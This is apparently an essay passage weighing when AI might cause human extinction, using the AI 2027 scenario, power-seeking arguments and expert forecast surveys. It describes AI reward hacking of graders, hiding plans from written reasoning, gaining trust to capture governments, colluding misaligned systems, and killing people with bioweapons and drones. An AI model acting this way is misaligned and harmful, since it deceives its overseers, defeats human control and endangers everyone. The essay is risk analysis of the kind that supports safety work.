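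Most of the physical work comes afterwards. In 2028 the United States and China create special economic zones where AI directs factory construction, and by the end of the year the factories make a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is really a compromise between two misaligned AIs. By mid-2030 people are obstructing Consensus-1's expansion, so it kills almost all of them with biological weapons and the rest with drones.

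In this scenario, superintelligence and the point of no return both come in December 2027, and the deaths come two and a half years later, in mid-2030. Even a scenario best known for its early dates puts human extinction after 2029.

Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario, explained this delay in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said the AI has little to lose by waiting, because people are very unlikely to take back control and a delay of a few years would forfeit only a tiny fraction of the resources it could eventually gather in space. It lacks an industrial base that would keep running without people, and it waits to kill them until it is extremely confident of having one. Lifland conceded that it is slightly odd for the AI to be sure of its control over people but unsure of its own supplies. He also said the group had not thought much about the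 exact timing. The year 2030 is therefore a weak basis for forecasting when people would die.

The rest of the scenario also calls for caution, because a story with this many details will be wrong about most of them, even though Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Lifland recalled giving a probability of only about 10 or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops in it. The scenario is more useful for identifying the conditions that AI would have to meet to cause extinction. Someone has to build AI this powerful, it has to be misaligned, and people have to lose control of it. It also has to be able to maintain itself without human labour, and it has to kill everyone instead of merely displacing them.

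### Would powerful AI seek power over people?

The argument that someone will soon build AI this powerful rests on the acceleration of AI research described in the previous section and on the commercial and military rewards for being first. The main objection is that progress may stall once AI has automated AI research. Lifland estimates a roughly one in five chance that going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence will take ten years or more.

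It is harder to forecast whether such AI would turn against people. The usual argument that it might is that developers cannot write down exactly what they value, so they reward something that approximates it, and a system can earn the reward without doing what they wanted. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI agent for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to seek the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Money, computing power and freedom from interference would help a much more capable system achieve almost any wrong goal it learned this way, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence.

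Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reasoning slides between three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many agents are therefore likely to pursue power.
- Many agents are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last claim leads to catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people seek total control over humanity, and most would find it unappealing. Anyone who argues that AI would seek such control has to show that AI would lack any comparable restraint.

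Misalignment alone does not show this, since an AI system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad thinks the argument needs far more extreme misalignment, such as a system that gives much too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to another goal that this harm hardly matters. He argues that the known failures are far less extreme and that many involve very simple systems. Training on an enormous variety of situations should leave fewer ways for a goal to go wrong, and language models interpret instructions much better than older systems did. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused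 and gave the right moral reasons.

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues treated power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and aimed to show that, in a certain sense, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. Thorstad argues that such theorems also fail to support the catastrophic claim. One difficulty is that developers do not choose a reward function at random, so a result about most possible ones doesn't settle what training will produce.

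Thorstad's distinctions are sound, and they show that "AI will take over" doesn't follow directly from "power is useful". His evidence from conversation is weaker. GPT-4o's answer shows that it can predict what people would object to, but a system can do this without being motivated to avoid it. The fictional Agent-4 would give the same answer, because it is very good at recognizing what its overseers want to hear. Power-seeking could also arise without reasoning about what power is useful for. In *AI 2027*, gaining influence and resources helps Agent-4 with so many of its training tasks that training reinforces these habits directly, until they become goals in themselves.

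The catastrophic claim is also broader than a forecast of catastrophe needs, because it concerns a wide range of agents. One sufficiently capable system might be enough to cause a catastrophe if the others could not or would not stop it. Showing that an argument fails to establish its conclusion also doesn't make the conclusion improbable. Someone who accepts all of Thorstad's criticisms could still reasonably put the chance of a dangerous degree of misalignment at 10%, though they would have little basis for 90%.

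Nobody has a good method for estimating the chance of misalignment. The AI Futures Project has quantitative models of when AI will reach milestones, but Lifland told AXRP that the group had nothing comparable for alignment. The team's median view before the work began was that AI would be misaligned, and Lifland said he was confused about how likely alignment was to go well.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project pointed to a real OpenAI training run in which models hacked the system that graded them to get higher scores. Researchers caught this partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. A model that left such plans out of its written reasoning would have been harder to catch. Cheating for a higher score is still far less serious than trying to take over the world.

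### How people could lose control

Lifland thinks it would usually be a mistake for a misaligned AI to try to escape from its developer. Leading companies control most of the specialised AI chips, so an escaped system would have less computing power than the AI systems it left behind and would soon be less capable than them. Its escape might also alert people to the danger. If it stayed and seemed trustworthy, the company would let it make more and more decisions because it made them better than people did. Government officials would see others becoming more productive with AI and feel pressure to use it too. People would give up control gradually, and each step would seem reasonable to them.

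Competition makes this harder to resist. For *AI 2027*, Lifland and his colleagues tried to write an ending in which people slowed down for longer than a few months to solve alignment, but they had trouble finding geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. The more hopeful ending they published has a slowdown of only a few months, and the people in it cannot be very confident that their fixes have worked.

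The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies. It rejects the view of AI as a separate species with its own plans. This position is plausible as long as people can check AI's work and take tasks back. A hospital can replace scheduling software it dislikes. Replacing AI is much harder for a government that relies on it to plan its defence and run its economy, if doing so means falling behind a rival and ignoring the best advice available. Whether AI remains a normal technology therefore depends partly on how much people choose to hand over to it.

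In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is clearly ahead of its American competitors, but Lifland now expects a closer race. Several companies with similar AI could use their systems to monitor one another's, and an aligned system might be able to expose a misaligned one. But closer competition also gives each company more reason to hurry. If all the leading systems were misaligned, they might cooperate, as the American and Chinese systems do in the scenario. Lifland was unsure whether they would, because that depends on how similar their goals are.

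### Factories, supply chains and detection

AI that killed everyone in 2026 would soon stop working, because it depends on people to mine metals, ship materials, run power plants, make chips and lay cables. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would recognise this dependence and try to preserve humanity. It could decide that people were unnecessary only if all this work were automated. They expect this automation to take a long time, because robotics progresses more slowly than software, and each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene.

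*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) makes a similar objection to *AI 2027*. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, has always assumed that superhuman AI is possible. He complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. He argues that no intelligence can duplicate global supply chains overnight, that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that preparing a coordinated worldwide attack without anyone noticing would be logistically impossible. He thinks people are wrong to assume that a smarter side will find some way to win in the physical world, as a much better player would in chess, because it still has to wait for materials.

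Some arithmetic supports his date. In the AI Futures Project's account, robots build factories that build more robots, until the robot economy is as large as the human one and has to supply its own materials and energy. If the robot economy starts in mid-2028 at 1% of the size of the human economy, it has to double about 6.6 times to match it.

| Doubling time | Time to match the human economy | Date reached |
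|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 years | early 2030 |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | late 2031 |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | early 2035 |
| 2 years | 13.3 years | late 2041 |

The human economy now takes about twenty years to double. In the scenario, a fully autonomous robot economy doubles in about one year, and in less time while it can still trade with people. At one year per doubling, the robot economy would have to start at a quarter of the human economy's size to match it by mid-2030. Part of this head start comes from converting existing factories, as countries did in the Second World War. The AI Futures Project points out that a car factory already makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't make chip plants, mines or power stations, and the slowest of these to build could delay everything else. An AI might manage with a much smaller economy than today's because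 it would not need to feed or house anyone, but it would still need every essential part of the supply chain.

Kaveh's point about detection is weaker against this scenario, because hardly any of the preparation is secret. Governments approve the special economic zones, investors compete to pay for them, and people take well-paid jobs building the factories. Everyone can see the robots, but people don't know what the AI will eventually use them for. Only the weapons need hiding, and by then AI is running much of the military and the monitoring.

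The limits Kaveh describes would delay the deaths, but they might not delay the point of no return. If the officials who could stop the AI trust its advice, a slow build-up only means that people live longer under its control. Factories that took until 2041 would delay the killing by eleven years, but nobody would regain the power to prevent it. In AI Futures Project's summary of the race ending, by the time the robot build-up begins, the AI has captured the US government so thoroughly that a shutdown is very unlikely.

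Slow construction could also help by giving people more time to discover what is happening while AI still needs human workers, who could in principle refuse to maintain the power plants. So Richards and colleagues are right that automation provides checkpoints, but a checkpoint is useful only if someone recognises the danger and has the authority to act. The disagreement is about whether people lose control when AI becomes physically able to defeat them, or earlier, when those in charge trust it and are no longer willing to switch it off. Supply chains could delay the point of no return for many years in the first case, but it could come within months of superintelligence in the second.

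An AI might also attack before it could do without human workers. Lifland mentioned another scenario, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, in which an AI releases a biological weapon and gives vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. The AI would need fewer robots because the survivors would do the work, but many people would remain alive, at least until machines could replace them.

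### Why kill everyone?

An AI that had taken control and no longer needed people might still not kill them. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and said that many of the scenario's authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. He thought that keeping people alive, for example by moving them all to Antarctica, would only slightly slow the AI's industrial expansion, so a very small amount of concern for people might be enough to save them. He also suggested that the AI might spare people as part of a bargain with aliens who care about humans. In this kind of bargain, called acausal trade, the parties never communicate but can predict one another's choices.

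The case for expecting extinction is that the AI might lack even that small amount of concern. People would occupy land and use energy that it wanted for something else, and they would pose a small but avoidable risk to it. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 kills them because they are in the way. People who survived in Antarctica would still have lost control of their future for good.

A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could kill everyone. It started from the hypothesis that humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed for AI to be conclusively an extinction threat in any scenario. Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* reports that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. The world's roughly 12,000 warheads could not irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires they started would produce less ash than the meteor that killed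 the dinosaurs. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species, but the team judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. Vermeer concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction.

Killing the last survivors would be the hardest part, and finding them would take machines. In the race ending, drones hunt down people in bunkers and submarines, which is possible only because robots have been multiplying for two years. The factories that Kaveh doubts would therefore let AI both survive without people and reach anyone a pandemic missed. If building the factories takes until the late 2030s, extinction before 2030 is very unlikely, even if AI takes control in 2027.

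### Multiplying the steps

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that AI of this power arrives by the end of 2029. Suppose also that, if it arrives, there is a 25% chance that it eventually causes extinction, and that, if it does, there is a 20% chance that the deaths occur between 2027 and 2029. The chance of extinction in those three years is then 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 2.5%. The chance that AI built by the end of 2029 causes extinction at any date is 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5%. The second figure is five times the first, and either could fairly appear in a headline as the risk from AI in the next three years.

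The 25% combines the chances of four of the steps. It would follow, for example, from a 70% chance that the AI is dangerously misaligned, an 80% chance that people then lose control of it, a 90% chance that it becomes self-sufficient, and a 50% chance that it kills everyone. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the overall chance of each step instead would give too low a result if the steps tend to occur together, as they might if a single mistake in training caused several of them.

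The objections affect these figures differently.

| Assumptions | AI arrives by end of 2029 | It leads to extinction | Deaths fall in 2027–2029 | Extinction in 2027–2029 | Extinction at any date from AI built by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 25% | 20% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Factories and supply chains take much longer | 50% | 25% | 1% | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Dangerous misalignment is half as likely | 50% | 12.5% | 20% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
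| Powerful AI is unlikely before 2030 | 10% | 25% | 20% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

If Kaveh is right only about how long construction takes, extinction by the end of 2029 becomes very unlikely, but the eventual risk from AI built by then does not change. He also thinks AI will probably never kill everyone, which would lower the 25% too if he is right. Thorstad's criticisms lower both results by the same proportion, because they concern whether AI would try to take power at all. Even the 20% in the starting case looks high. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and the deaths still come after 2029, so extinction by the end of 2029 would require superintelligence to arrive that early and act faster.

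The 12.5% includes cases in which extinction could still be prevented at the end of 2029. If AI this powerful arrived in November 2029 and governments took two years to trust it, the point of no return would come in late 2031.

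## How estimates of catastrophe are spread over time

A single probability for a whole century, such as Ord's one in six, does not show how much of the risk falls in 2027 to 2029. Working that out requires the same people to give estimates for at least two dates, and few who speak publicly about AI risk have done so. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for estimates by 2030, 2050 and 2100 in two projects, one in 2022 and one in 2026.

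### The survey of May and June 2026

The Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys on AI for experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts in one earlier round were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

The ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and dealt with catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people, within five years. This is far short of extinction, since a pandemic that killed one person in five would count even though over six billion people would survive it. The definition also excludes an AI takeover that killed no one.

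The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size in two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. If progress is rapid, AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median experts' answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
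| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk by 2050 and by 2100 five times as high, and the risk by 2030 more than twelve times as high. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

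The rapid figures are more useful for judging the near term because they largely set aside the dispute about timelines. Someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 can't dismiss the median of 1% on the grounds that the panel expects powerful AI too late, because the experts were assuming that AI would equal the best humans by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when they were not asked to assume a particular scenario. These estimates are lower than those for the rapid scenario because most of the panel doubts that progress will be that fast. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in 2025 gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, the slow scenario 28%, and a moderate scenario the rest.

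Those percentages are not quite probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) points out that the question was about what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The Institute revised its report in response. The critique also objects that even the 2025 slow scenario described something close to AGI. If the experts read it that way in 2026, their figures for the slow scenario apply to a world with fairly powerful AI, and the risk would be lower still if progress stalled.

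### From cumulative risk to yearly hazard rates

The estimates for the three dates imply a hazard rate for each period. In the rapid scenario, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from mid-2026 to the end of 2030 is 99%. Spread over about 4.5 years, that is a 0.99^(1/4.5), or 0.9978, chance of avoiding one each year, so the hazard rate is about 0.22% a year.

The chance of surviving to the end of 2050 is 95%, so the chance of surviving from 2031 to 2050, given survival through 2030, is 0.95/0.99, or 0.9596. Its twentieth root is 0.9979, which gives a hazard rate of about 0.21% a year. For 2051 to 2100, the chance of survival is 0.90/0.95, or 0.9474. Its fiftieth root is 0.9989, which gives a hazard rate of about 0.11% a year.

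| Period | Slow progress | No scenario | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% a year | 0.07% a year | 0.22% a year |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% a year | 0.09% a year | 0.21% a year |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% a year | no estimate | 0.11% a year |

With rapid progress, the annual risk stays level until the middle of the century and then halves, whereas with slow progress it more than doubles after 2030 and then falls. Neither scenario has a sharp peak in 2027 to 2029. A 10% risk over those three years would require an annual risk of about 3.5%, more than fifteen times the figure for rapid progress.

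These rates are averages, so the risk in some years could be higher. The medians limit how much higher it could be before 2030. Even if the entire 1% fell in 2027, 2028 and 2029, the hazard rate would be only about a third of one per cent a year. The rate could be higher in the early 2030s. If all the risk for 2031 to 2050 fell in the first five years, the hazard rate would be about 0.8% a year, nearly four times the earlier rate. This is roughly what one would expect from people who think that AI will overtake humans around 2030 and that the danger will follow soon after.

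The definition also dates a catastrophe by when the deaths occur, so an expert could give a very low estimate for 2030 and still believe that the point of no return will probably come before then.

The panel expects smaller disasters sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters think that such an event, if it happens, has a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance of coming by 2035. Some in these two groups expected events like this to frighten governments into protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, which is one reason the estimates for the larger catastrophe differ so much.

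### Why the medians may describe nobody

The calculation above treats 1%, 5% and 10% as if one person had given all three. In fact each is the median of a separate set of answers, and the person in the middle for 2030 may be near the top or bottom for 2100. Suppose the panel had only three members:

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 2% | 12% |
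| C | 0.1% | 5% | 6% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The medians are exactly those of the rapid scenario and imply a level risk until 2050, but no one on this panel believes that the risk is level. A puts most of the danger before 2031, B puts most of it after 2050, and C puts nearly all of it in between.

The average for 2030 is also about 3%, three times the median. Someone with no idea which of the three to trust should act on the average, because there is a one in three chance that A is the one to trust. Medians are still a sensible way to report a survey, since one extreme answer can distort an average, but they can hide the views of a worried minority.

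*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all questions, roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel may well include a minority who expect the risk to peak before 2030, but they are not typical of it.

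### The 2022 tournament

The Institute's earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in various risks. They worked alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for persuading others. A post Hadshar wrote with the Institute gives the median forecasts for AI. Catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

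| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups disagreed most about the near term. The experts' estimate of extinction risk was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only eight times theirs for 2100. Both groups put most of the risk after 2030. For a catastrophe, the experts' medians imply a hazard rate of about 0.04% a year up to 2030, 0.24% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.15% from 2051 to 2100. The superforecasters' hazard rate for extinction was highest after 2050.

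The tournament also gives some idea of how much lower an extinction estimate should be than a catastrophe estimate. Among the AI experts, extinction made up a quarter of the catastrophe risk by 2100 but only about 6% by 2030. Forecasters with low estimates argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. If the same proportions applied to the rapid scenario of 2026, the chance of extinction would be about 0.06% by 2030 and 2.5% by 2100. This conversion is crude because it combines estimates from two different groups of people, but it is better than treating the 1% and 10% catastrophe estimates as extinction risks.

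In a follow-up questionnaire, the two groups also differed about the very long term. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the AI experts gave 6% and 7%. The superforecasters placed two thirds of the risk in the twenty-second century, decades after AGI's arrival, whereas the experts placed most of it before 2100.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they scored people partly on how well they predicted the other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best had lower estimates of extinction risk. Among superforecasters, for instance, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38% overall and 0.088% in the top fifth. This might mean that better judges of risk worry less. But superforecasters are a small social group who spend a lot of time discussing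 forecasts with one another, and their higher scores came from predicting one another's views, which is a different skill from predicting extinction.

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, which allowed a more direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did so that month. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

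The rest of the record doesn't show that the more worried group had better judgment. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and experts were even more overoptimistic than superforecasters about the cost of green hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Most importantly, the Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were neither more nor less worried than the others.

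The check weakens the tournament's figures for 2030, because people who thought it very unlikely that AI would be this good at mathematics by 2025 had little reason to fear that it would kill anyone by 2030. But the 2026 survey shows only a modest change. Experts gave a 0.35% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 in 2022 and 0.3% in 2026. Little more than half of the time remained by then, so the implied hazard rate rose by about half. The figure for 2050 fell from 5% to 2%. Much of this probably reflects who answered, since the 2022 medians come from about 30 AI experts and the 2026 panel also includes economists and policy staff.

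### Estimates of 10% and higher

People who work on AI safety usually give much higher figures. In the February 2026 survey where AI safety leaders gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, they also estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The 25% can't be compared directly with the tournament's 3% because it includes disempowerment. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and attributed the rest of their estimate to disempowerment.

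The respondents were attending a summit on existential security, and few people who think the risk is negligible attend such a meeting or get invited. The results include only those who agreed to share their answers. The survey had no question about risk by 2030, though respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give somewhat higher estimates of risk. Spread evenly, a 25% risk by 2100 is about 0.4% a year. That is less than twice the rate in LEAP's rapid scenario, and it covers a wider set of outcomes.

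Individual researchers have given shorter windows. Announcing his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In October, Alex Turner, who led the 2021 attempt to prove that AI would seek power, put the chance of the same outcome within ten years at one in three. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) notes that he called this an intuitive judgment and that a month earlier he had given the same figure for an AI takeover without specifying a date.

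Spreading each estimate evenly over its window gives a rough idea of what it would mean for 2027 to 2029.

| Estimate | Outcome | Window | Probability | Share for 2027–2029 if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | To the end of 2030 | 1% | 0.7% |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | To 2100 | 25% | 1.1% |
| Hubinger | Everyone dies | To September 2036 | Over 10% | Over 3% |
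| Turner | Everyone dies | To October 2036 | 33% | 11% |

Spreading Hubinger's estimate evenly over time probably overstates the risk he sees in these years. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers the risk from current models low, which suggests that he places most of the danger later in the decade. His figure is still far above the LEAP median, even though it concerns the death of everyone rather than one person in ten.

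Selection bias is hard to separate from expertise. People who fear AI are more likely to go into alignment research, and reporters are more likely to quote a researcher who says 10% than one who says 0.1%. But Hubinger also works with models that most of the LEAP panel has never seen. According to Axios, critics suspect the AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. That motive is hard to reconcile with the rest of Hubinger's statement, in which he wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one.

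Different wording doesn't explain the whole gap between worried and unworried people. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk the same question. The concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

### How outcomes and windows change in the retelling

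Within days, two articles had moved the end date of Hubinger's estimate from 2036 to 2030. The Irish Times did so in its headline, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but then restated his estimate as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. The earlier date raises the implied hazard rate from about 1% a year to about 2.4%. A likely source of the confusion is Coxon's phrase about the end of the decade, which had no probability attached.

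The outcome an estimate refers to can also change when the estimate is cited. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Two days later, the Forecasting Research Institute cited the same figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Axios also lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20% for extinction, with no date, and Elon Musk at up to 20%. Neither figure shows how much of the danger falls before 2030.

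MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 surveyed experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The survey's threshold for catastrophe was far lower than LEAP's. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* explains that a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion was enough. A severe cyberattack could cause such a loss without killing anyone, so the result is closer to the LEAP panel's estimates for smaller disasters than to its 1% estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity.

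Shendruk objects mainly that the 10% isn't based on data, and the economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks making up a number when the question is too complicated. They are right that nobody can derive these figures from a record of past extinctions. Small changes in wording can also change the figures enormously. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one form of the question and one in 15 million with another. But low estimates are open to the same objection, since 0.01% has no firmer basis than 10%, and any decision about how much to spend on prevention depends on some estimate, even if nobody states it.

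Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He explains that the figure is not meant to be precise and reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain unresolved. He is arguing for a pause in AI development, and he belongs to the same self-selected group as the summit's respondents because he has spent almost a decade working on where AI is heading and what could go wrong.

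Irving gives no date for the deaths, but he thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years, or up to some time between late 2028 and 2036, will determine the outcome. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and wrote that most people could then die, as Axios reports. His warning about timing covers only the loss of control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" that this will happen "in the very near term", without a number. Both warnings are compatible with the LEAP panel's 1% estimate for mass death by 2030, because the panel estimated when people would die, while Irving and Christiano were describing when it would become too late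 to prevent those deaths.

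## Three arguments for dealing with near-term extinction first

Someone who puts the chance of human extinction by 2030 well below 1% can still think that preventing it should come before improving the long-run future. People defend this view with three arguments. In the argument from present lives, only people alive today count. The argument from order starts from the fact that no good future is possible unless humanity survives. The argument from deadlines is that people must work now on a risk due in the next few years but can put off work on distant ones.

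### The argument from present lives

1. Advanced AI might kill everyone now alive.
2. Extra effort can make this noticeably less likely.
3. That effort saves more present lives for its cost than it would save elsewhere.
4. Preventing extinction should therefore come first, even if future generations count for nothing.

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%, saves 8.2 million lives in expectation. That figure is an average, since the effort has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise changes nothing.

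Scott Alexander made a similar calculation in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. A one in a million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's recommended charities could save for about $30 million. He thought that spending $30 million on existential risk would probably reduce it by much more than one in a million, and so save more present lives than the charities would.

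The researcher Carl Shulman made the case on ordinary economic grounds in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*. Governments already pay to reduce their citizens' risk of death, and spending on existential risk can be justified in the same way. Shulman and Thornley do the calculation for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They propose a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

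Since the world population will stay below 9 billion over that decade, such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine Americans, and the programme would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved through small reductions in many people's risk at $7 million or more, which makes these lives worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount the benefit by 7% a year, as if all of it came at the end of the decade, and get $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, and this alone is more than the programme costs.

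The economist Charles Jones reached a similar result for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He values an American life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In his central case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on prevention every year for the ten years. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1%. Gilson (2026) notes that even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones says the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

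These calculations make a good case that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes, but they don't show that AI extinction should come before everything else. Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion of spending, of which at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance and most of the rest goes to pandemics. A government can also fund many programmes that pass a cost-benefit test, so passing the test doesn't show that a programme should take priority over the others.

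Eli Lifland raised this objection in 2022 in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. He argued that people deciding where to give money or time should compare existential risk with the best opportunities worldwide, rather than with what the US government will pay to save an American. If Shulman and Thornley's programme cuts the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives worldwide at about $80,000 each. GiveWell (2021, figures updated November 2025) puts the cost of saving a life through its top charities at $3,500 to $5,500. The $80,000 figure ignores the smaller disasters the programme would also prevent, and Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, but even that reduction would cost $16,000 per life.

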